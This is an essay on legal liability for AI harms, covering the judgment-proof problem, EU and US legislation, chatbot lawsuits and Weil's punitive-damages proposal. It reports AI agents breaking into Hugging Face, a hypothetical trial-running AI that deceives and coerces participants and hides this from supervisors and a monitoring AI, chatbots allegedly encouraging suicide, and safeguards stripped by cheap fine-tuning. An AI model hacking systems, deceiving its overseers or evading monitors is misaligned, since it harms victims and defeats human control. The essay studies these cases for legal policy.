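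An experiment from 2023 suggests how hard misuse is to prevent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model from Meta how to get hold of live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. The researchers then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. Arbel and colleagues, who open their article with this experiment, point out that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. Even so, a company can hardly call misuse unforeseeable after researchers have shown that safeguards can be removed for about $200, which weakens the defense of superseding cause.

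Winning a lawsuit over a dangerous AI model might not help much if people have already downloaded the model. Lemley and Casey had considered a court order withdrawing a dangerous machine from service, the "robot death penalty", but no order can recall a file from everyone who has copied it. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, fits in a file of about 140 gigabytes that a person with an ordinary internet connection can download in a little over an hour.

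Of all the gaps, lawyers had seen loss of control most clearly but discussed it least. McGinnis and Scherer each discussed it at length, and LoPucki described how a company without humans might shelter a program that nobody controlled. Vladeck touched on it when he discussed HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the liability proposals depended on someone being able to repair the machine or take it off the road after an accident.

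### The judgment-proof problem

Legal writers also tended to assume that the defendant could pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) modeled what happens when people or firms cannot pay a court judgment in full. The model covers accidents in general, but the shortfall is most striking for very large losses.

If an AI company worth $1 billion has a new model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a court can take only what the company has, so the company expects to pay 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. It therefore has a financial reason to treat the danger as a hundredth of its real size.

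Now suppose more testing would cut the chance of disaster to half a percent. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. The table shows the most the company would spend on it under different rules.

| Rule | Most the company would spend on the testing |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million |
| Negligence | $10 million |
| Strict liability, with compulsory insurance for $10 billion | $55 million |
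| Strict liability, if the company could pay the whole loss | $500 million |

Under strict liability, the company loses everything after a disaster however careful it was, so testing saves it an average of $5 million, or half a percent of $1 billion. Under negligence, testing saves it an average of $10 million, because a careful company owes nothing. This assumes that a court would call the failure to test careless and that the victims could prove it. Strict liability therefore gives this company half as much incentive to test as negligence does, even though it sounds like the tougher rule. The makers of the delivery robot would have taken the same precautions under either rule because they could afford to pay for every broken hip.

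Insurance helps because the insurer has money at stake when the company does not. If the insurer can see the testing and price it accurately, the premium for $10 billion of cover falls by $50 million, and the company saves the other $5 million on its own account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains that the law has to make such cover compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against debts it will never pay. The paper also reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies respond to being judgment-proof. Full cover in the example would cost at least $1 billion, the company's entire value. If the company cannot earn that much from the model, it probably should not release it. The harder objection is that someone has to estimate the 1 percent, and no insurer has a record of past AI disasters to work from.

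The liability literature of the 2010s mentioned the problem of defendants who cannot pay for the harm they cause, but did not analyze it fully. Karnow had suggested in 1996 that his Registry might need to cap what it paid. Scherer's fund would have covered the victims of insolvent companies, but only where the agency had certified the system. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant described the same problem in cases where the robot itself is the defendant and has too little money. The Commission's experts supported compulsory insurance, mainly with vehicles and drones in mind. Shavell's own 2020 article on accident liability was about autonomous vehicles, whose accidents are mostly small enough for insurers to cover.

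Mitja Kovac, an economist in Ljubljana, is the main exception. He published a book on judgment-proof robots in 2020, and Kovac (2021) then argued that if AI developed in ways its designers had not intended, the judgment-proof problem might undermine both of tort law's aims, deterring carelessness and compensating victims. Others took up the idea only later. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, called the prospect of human extinction "an extreme judgment-proof problem" and proposed that governments charge developers a fee in proportion to the risk. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggested making the leading companies jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay. If ten companies like the one above were jointly liable, victims could collect up to $10 billion instead of $1 billion, and each company would have a reason to watch the other nine.

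The leading developers of 2026 are worth far more than $1 billion, so the original example now fits smaller companies better, perhaps including the pharmacy's software supplier. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same weakness in AI legal advice, which often comes from young companies with limited funds. The example still works for the largest developers if the damages are larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion.

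### What law professors believed

Two surveys from about 2021 give some idea of professional opinion before ChatGPT. In one of them, *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy*, Martínez and Tobia (2023) surveyed more than 600 American law professors, most of them at the fifty top-ranked schools. Of the 512 who answered the section on legal theory, 6.5 percent accepted or leaned toward accepting that some "artificially intelligent beings" are persons, 85.7 percent rejected this or leaned against it, and the rest gave answers such as "it depends".

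The professors were asked, "insofar as domestic law should protect" the interests of persons, "which of the following categories includes at least some 'persons'". Only 40.3 percent said yes for corporations, which American law has treated as persons for some two centuries, so many respondents must have been answering who deserves protection rather than who is already a legal person. On that reading, far fewer thought that some AI deserved protection than thought so of animals (30.5 percent) or people who will live only in the very distant future (34.5 percent).

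The wording of the question matters. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, report that in a separate survey just over a third of law professors saw a reasonable legal basis for letting a *sentient* AI, one able to feel pleasure and pain, bring a lawsuit. They also surveyed 1,061 American adults, a third of whom said that sentient AI includes some persons. Perhaps the professors in the first survey were thinking of the programs they knew.

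Martínez and Tobia also found that 82.5 percent of respondents accepted negligence as the default standard for accidents and 22.2 percent accepted strict liability, so Vladeck's case for strict liability ran against the prevailing view in the profession. Respondents said technology law should be more central to legal scholarship than it was.

The survey that included the question on lawsuits also asked 516 legal academics in the English-speaking world how far law could protect future generations. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter report that 74.5 percent agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the world a century or more from now. When the survey asked about particular dangers, the figures were 84 percent for climate change and 56 percent for artificial intelligence, the lowest of any, according to a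 summary by Harris.

These percentages measure professors' confidence in law rather than their fear of AI. A professor who thought the danger real but beyond the reach of any statute would have said no. The answers are also not quite consistent. More professors agreed that law can predictably affect the distant future through the climate than agreed that it can do so at all, although the first claim implies the second. Winter noticed a similar oddity with environmental law, which scored higher than law as a whole. In Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), he suggested that climate change scored well because people know much more about how to limit it than about how to make AI do what its makers intend. This is plausible, and lawyers had also been working on climate change for decades.

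### The groups that began to fill the gap

From about 2018 a few small groups worked directly on the law and politics of advanced AI. One of the earliest was the Governance of AI Program at Oxford, later the Centre for the Governance of AI, which developed within Bostrom's institute under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, begun in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change a government's priorities whatever its politics. For example, if advanced AI made it easy to discover a weapon able to destroy humanity, people who dislike international monitoring and people who favour it should both support more of it than they did before. This method avoids having to settle which politics is right, but the paper does not address specific laws because it leaves concrete policies to later work.

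In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, applied a legal idea to the problem of making AI do what people want. Suppose a company rewards a robot for every box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker would walk around it even if the employment contract didn't mention it. Economists call such contracts incomplete, since no one can write down every circumstance in advance. They work anyway because courts, customs and common sense supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI researchers should spend less effort on perfect instructions and more on machines that can fill the gaps in the same way. This was a more useful way to frame the disagreement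 between Scherer and McGinnis over how hard it is to give a machine human values. It did not settle the question, because a worker who breaks the vase risks being fired and knows what vases mean to people, while the robot has to learn both the custom and a reason to follow it.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a new kind of regulator in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy supervision from one of these companies, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The proposal addresses Scherer's complaint that agencies are slow and cannot pay for experts. Its weakness for advanced AI risk is that the government would judge the private regulators by their results, so one that ignored a 1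 percent chance of catastrophe would appear to meet its targets until the catastrophe happened. Like the company it supervised, it would also be unable to pay the resulting damages.

The Legal Priorities Project was the group closest to the legal profession. Its founder, Christoph Winter, taught law in Mexico City, and its name reflects a belief that legal scholars should choose their questions by how much good the answers could do. The project published its research agenda in January 2021. It also worked outside AI. *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*, which Winter wrote with Condon and Schuett, applied the same approach to climate law. One of the project's early working papers was about how antitrust law would treat a professional body of engineers that forbade its members to build unsafe AI. It argued that a court could plausibly weigh the ban's good and bad effects on competition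 instead of condemning it automatically, but not that the ban would be legal. The American Bar Association might have asked a similar question about its members who advise AI companies.

In the 2021 interview with Hear This Idea, Winter suggested that criminal law could punish a company for developing very powerful AI without making sure it is safe. Winter compared this to laws in some countries that punish a person who sets fire to a house even if nobody was inside, because somebody might have been. Prosecutors could enforce such a rule before any harm occurred and against managers personally, so it would matter less that the company could not pay for a disaster. They would still need to show that the work was dangerous, and courts would be reluctant to convict anyone while experts disagreed about that.

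These groups were tiny compared with the profession. Bliss wrote in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) that the wider movement against existential risk had only recently begun to explore what lawyers could do. The study drew on 53 interviews and close observation of the Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI. One interviewee said that lawmakers would ask how they could think about the subject with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

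### Was the omission reasonable?

Arbel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that legal scholarship had "thus far offered little" to the debate on regulating AI as a technology, and that computer scientists and technologists dominated it. They suggest this was because progress in machine learning had been halting until recently, which persuaded people that real artificial intelligence was impossible or generations away.

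In fairness to the legislators of the 2010s, a statute from 2016 would probably have regulated the wrong thing. The European Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot, for example, would not have covered ChatGPT. Existing law is also more flexible than its critics tend to admit. Winter complained in the 2021 interview that people discuss new rules for a technology without checking what current law already says about unsafe products.

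The difficulty of forecasting AI is a weak defense of scholars, who could have filled some of the gaps without a forecast. Shavell's article was 24 years old when McGinnis wrote, and applying it to a company with a dangerous model takes a few lines of arithmetic. In 2011, Calo described products with uses their makers could not foresee, and American lawyers had argued for years over what gun makers and websites owe the victims of their customers.

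Only loss of control depended on a prediction, and the predictions available at the time did not justify ignoring it. Bostrom and colleagues cite surveys in which most machine learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060. Those forecasts turned out to be too slow, but even they placed the problem within the careers of students already in law school, since someone who entered in 2018 at the age of 23 would be 55 in 2050. Writing an article takes much less work than passing a statute, and law reviews publish on more remote subjects. Yet none of the 87 We Robot papers was mainly about humans losing control of AI.

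Arbel and colleagues slightly overstate the neglect. In the footnotes supporting their claim, they cite two recent exceptions and several earlier works on regulating algorithms, including Tutt's, but not McGinnis or Scherer, whose certification scheme was for AI in general. Legal scholars in 2024 were therefore overlooking some of their own field's work.

Alignment research in computer science also "has generally overlooked" law, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include lawyers and computer scientists, Gillian Hadfield among them, and they want to build a field called "legal alignment", which concerns the design of AI systems rather than the regulation of AI companies.

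They set out three ways to use law. A developer could train a system to obey the legal rules that would bind a human in its place. Such a system would not lie about a product it was selling, for example, even if fraud law did not apply to software. A system facing an unclear instruction could interpret it using the methods judges apply to unclear statutes. And designers could copy legal arrangements for trust and delegated authority, roughly as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had begun to do with contracts.

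Basing an AI model's principles on law could make them more legitimate. At present a company writes the principles its model follows, often with little public scrutiny, while a legislature has to answer to voters. But somebody must decide which country's law applies, and criminal law depends on ideas such as intent that are hard to apply to machines. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties and describe legal compliance as a lower bound, not a complete solution. Lemley and Casey also saw a risk that a machine might break the law whenever the benefit outweighed the penalty.

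Legal alignment supplies better rules, but that solves only part of the problem because AI systems can break rules that already exist. For example, breaking into another company's computers was already a crime when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

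## Liability in AI policy since 2021

In the 2010s, Vladeck, Abbott and others argued over who should compensate people harmed by an AI system and what those people must prove, questions that laws against hacking do not settle. European lawmakers took up these questions directly. American lawmakers mostly wrote rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as a duty to publish safety plans, and left compensation to judges applying older law.

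### The AI Liability Directive

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and to require them to carry insurance. Axel Voss, who wrote the report behind the request, had tried in 2016 to cut the warning about human survival from the robotics resolution. The proposal capped an operator's liability for deaths and injuries at €2 million per incident, shared among the victims. If one malfunction killed a thousand people, each family would get €2,000. Like the limited liability Parliament had suggested in 2017, this cap would have weakened the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

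The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 left out both strict liability and the cap. Victims would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have made this easier. A court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and presumed carelessness if the company refused. Once a victim had shown carelessness, the court could also have presumed that the carelessness influenced what the system did.

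Under the directive, if the maker of the delivery robot had broken a legal duty to test it among pedestrians, the woman outside the bakery would have had to show that the maker skipped the tests, that this probably affected how the robot behaved, and that the robot injured her. She would not have had to explain how the missing tests led the robot to stop slowing down at doorways. The directive would not have helped her if the maker had done all the tests, which was the case Vladeck had wanted a new rule to cover.

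The Commission's explanatory memorandum traces the proposal to the expert group on liability that the Commission set up in 2018. Abbott and Pagallo, two of the decade's writers on robots and law, were members of the group and helped to produce its advice. The directive did not adopt either writer's best-known idea, which were Abbott's proposal to compare machines with reasonable people and Pagallo's proposal to give robots a fund like the Roman *peculium*.

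In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the EU's AI Act and its new product liability rules were enough. Voss, who was steering the directive through Parliament, objected. Each of the 27 member states therefore still applies its own law to negligence claims involving AI.

### Software under the Product Liability Directive

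The EU replaced its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive defines software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or runs it remotely, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

National governments have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into their own law (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until their country has passed a law implementing it, so victims in a country that misses the deadline will mostly have to rely on the older rules.

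The directive addresses several complaints from the 2010s. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later if it came from software, updates or missing security fixes still under its control. The expert group had recommended almost the same rule in 2019. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. The woman outside the bakery could probably win without the engineer and the economist she might need in an American court.

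Under the directive, victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. In ActuIA's example, a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but the customer cannot claim under the directive if the agent wastes their savings. The mother who was tricked by a cloned voice into paying a ransom could not claim under it either.

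The other limit, which matters more for advanced AI risk, is that a manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product, although countries may remove this defense for some products. Developers of general-purpose models often find new abilities in them after release, so they could use the unforeseeable behavior Karnow described as a defense.

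The 2024 directive dropped a provision of the 1985 rules that let each country cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, the EU's currency unit at the time. The new directive does not require insurance, however, so a company without enough assets to pay damages could still leave most of its victims unpaid.

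### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack, and then take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm.

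Negligence law usually applies the standard of reasonable care after someone gets hurt. SB 1047 would have let the state enforce it earlier, somewhat as Scherer's Act would have used certification to intervene before harm occurred. Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. Injured people would have kept their right to sue for negligence.

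Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The bill's sponsors came mainly from the movement concerned with advanced AI risk, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill also had one link to older technology law through Lawrence Lessig, who had defended internet law against Easterbrook in the 1990s. He signed a letter supporting the bill with Russell and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

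Newsom then asked a small group of experts for advice, and its June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, includes all three and drops the duty of care. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. Employees can sue over retaliation for raising concerns, but the law gives injured members of the public no new claim.

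SB 53 puts loss of control into a statute. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading the control of its developer or user and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have qualified only under a separate category, for models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

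The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and lets only the state sue under it.

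Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, resembled the legal writing of the 2010s more closely. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would have had a defense in lawsuits over injuries. The bill combined Scherer's proposal to reduce liability through certification with Clark and Hadfield's proposal for licensed private regulators. It does not credit them, and its drafters may not have read their work. The bill stalled in committee.

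### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, the federal bill closest to the liability debate, came out of the chatbot lawsuits. In September 2025 two parents who blamed chatbots for their sons' suicides testified before a Senate subcommittee, and about two weeks later Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue.

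According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators. It would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could give victims stronger protection. The bill therefore has a known source in general product liability law, but nothing in it shows the influence of Vladeck or the other robot-law scholars, and it does not adopt their idea of strict liability for unexplained accidents.

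Hawley also introduced an ex ante bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program, which would examine dangers including loss of control. A company that released a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face brought liability back to Congress in 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models, to give those companies more reason to prevent such attacks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and that the senior Democrat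 on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks the same day.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main provisions. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the leading developers and their models, and the developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from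 its developer's control.

The thresholds follow SB 53, but the requirement that the risk be "imminent" probably matters more. If evaluators thought a model had a 1 percent chance of escaping and killing a million people sometime in the next three years, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives, but a judge might reasonably conclude that the danger was not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft, which would override some state laws, might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The article links to criticism from Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported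 that Anthropic has promised changes.

| Measure | Who must do what | When it acts | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn 2025) | Companies hand over evidence and answer a presumption that their fault affected the system | Ex post | Victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Manufacturers, including software developers, pay for harm from defects | Ex post | Victims |
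| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of the largest models plan, test and take reasonable care against mass harm | Mostly ex ante | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Ex ante, with reports afterward | Attorney general, and employees over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Ex ante, with reports afterward | Attorney general |
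| AI LEAD Act (proposed 2025) | Developers pay for harm from defective designs and missing warnings | Ex post | Victims, states and the federal government |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed 2025) | Developers submit advanced systems for federal testing | Ex ante | Federal government |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Developers undergo evaluation, and evaluators report imminent risks | Ex ante | Federal government, to block a model |

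### Whether a chatbot is a product

While Congress debated, American judges had to decide whether existing law covered chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts had long hesitated to treat software as a product under strict liability. Courts generally do not let people sue over the ideas in a book or a game as if those ideas were defective goods.

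The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on a chatbot app, and his mother sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. Some concerned what the characters had told her son, and others concerned the app's design, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like people. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

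Google had not made the app, but the judge let the claims against it proceed too. The mother had alleged that Google contributed technology and computing infrastructure to the model behind the characters, and that its own researchers had warned of the dangers. If she could prove enough of this, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Under that theory, the developer of a general-purpose model could also be liable when another company builds the final service, although Google was allegedly much more involved than a company that only rents out a model.

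Lawyers read the decision differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts will examine how software works rather than exempt it as a category. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product. The first reading is closer to the judge's words, but the ruling came at an early stage, when courts assume a plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the decision.

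Calo predicted in 2015 that courts would become less tolerant of software makers once software could injure people. The judge in this case was less tolerant, but the ruling's discussion of products relies on the American Law Institute's summaries of tort law, a Florida case about the Lyft app, and decisions about social media rather than on robot law.

According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, California courts also disagree about whether social media platforms are products, and the court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* ruled that they are not. The product claims therefore never reached the jury, and the plaintiff's win against Meta in March 2026 was only for negligence.

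In February 2026 the state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing. Several of their claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot themselves. A former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge has allowed the family's suit to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In another case, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that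 killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The Florida case comes close to the question of misuse that most earlier liability literature neglected. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, developers would face less risk from lawsuits by victims of much larger attacks. If it rejects the argument, the widow must still prove that the chatbot's help made a difference. She must also overcome a free speech defense, which she has asked the court to reject, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

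On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these complaints with the claims that Meta had settled in August. Attorneys general often rely on consumer protection laws, under which it may not matter whether ChatGPT is a product.

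A state could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill that would declare the most advanced models products and their developers manufacturers. It would let courts hold several companies in the chain liable for the whole loss, much as Vladeck's common enterprise theory would.

### The American Law Institute's principles

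Judges seeking guidance on tort law often turn to the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. In 1965 it published a rule of strict liability for defective products, and most states adopted some version of it over the next two decades. The institute cannot make law, but few other private groups have influenced accident law as much.

In October 2024 the American Law Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI, led by Geistfeld, who in 2017 had proposed judging driverless cars by the testing record of the whole fleet. According to *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project covers bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld said there were still too few court decisions to summarize, so the institute is writing principles, addressed mainly to legislatures, agencies and private organizations.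 The difficulties he lists include general-purpose systems, opaque decisions, long supply chains and open-source models, most of which legal writers had already discussed in the 2010s.

The decade's scholarship has its clearest route into current law through the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project's named participants include Calo, Karnow, Choi, Bayern, Abraham and Diamantis. They also include Lucy Thomson, who worked on the ABA's Resolution 604, Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the Commission's 2019 expert group, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list does not show how much influence any of them has.

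The ALI's project may not end up favoring strict liability. Geistfeld's co-reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, has argued that tort law should play a supporting role in governing advanced AI. One paper posted on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models.

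Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability, which many scholars favor for much the same reasons as Vladeck. Geistfeld argues that, because of the cost of insurance, it would make compensation much more expensive and could hurt the people it is meant to protect. To take invented figures, a health insurer might need $70,000 in premiums to pay a $60,000 hospital bill, while delivering the same $60,000 through a lawsuit might cost $110,000, including both sides' legal fees. Customers would bear much of the difference through higher prices.

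This argument deserves to be taken seriously for injuries such as broken hips. It is weaker for catastrophes, because an ordinary health insurer could not pay for those either, and liability for them is mainly meant to make the company more careful beforehand.

The project was still in preliminary drafts when Geistfeld discussed it on a 2026 podcast, described in Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. The participants were due to consider a draft that June.

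### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil of Touro University's law school has proposed the most ambitious use of liability against advanced AI risk. Weil had previously worked mainly on climate law, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and that background helps explain the proposal. An AI developer, like a power station that emits carbon dioxide, imposes a risk on people who have no say in it. Governments can tax carbon because they can roughly estimate the harm from each ton. The risk from a particular AI model is much harder to measure in advance, but accidents it causes should be easier to trace to a company than climate damage is, so Weil prefers liability to a tax.

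Weil wants strict liability because plaintiffs would struggle to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil points out that courts do not treat a decision against building the system as such a precaution. The precedent for strict liability is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which Vladeck could not use for driverless cars. In Noema, Weil compares the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

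Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, since a company may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposed using punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter the defendant. Courts would charge the company for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when the same kind of system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

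Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the weaker AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury then calculates the damages:

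1. Compensation comes to 100 × $100,000, or $10 million.
2. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.
3. The expected cost of that risk is 0.2 percent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. Dividing $2 billion among the 100 participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. The paper's example meets this goal only if a near miss is certain. If the chance of a near miss were one in ten, the company would expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion award, or $200 million, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To correct this, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which few companies could pay. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award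 must be and the less likely a company is to be able to pay it, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

Weil accepts that the plan would fail if near misses were unlikely. The breach of Hugging Face is some evidence that they happen. If the breach had cost Hugging Face $5 million and a jury estimated a 0.1 percent chance that the same behavior would lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe, OpenAI would owe $1 billion more. That would be a huge windfall for Hugging Face, but the payment is meant to influence OpenAI's behavior.

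A related objection is that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. For example, the company running the drug trial could forbid its system to contact volunteers, which would stop this kind of lawsuit but leave the system just as prone to deceive its supervisors. Weil calls this a potential problem but sees no strong reason to think it likely. Weil proposes making the punitive award depend on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, which would require juries to estimate another quantity that nobody has measured.

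The probability is hard to estimate, and the size of the award depends on it. If the jury in the drug case had chosen 0.02 percent, the punitive award would have been $200 million, and at 2 percent it would have been $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if officials never state it, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Weil is right about regulators, but an agency can set a rough safety standard without choosing an exact figure, while a jury has to name a sum.

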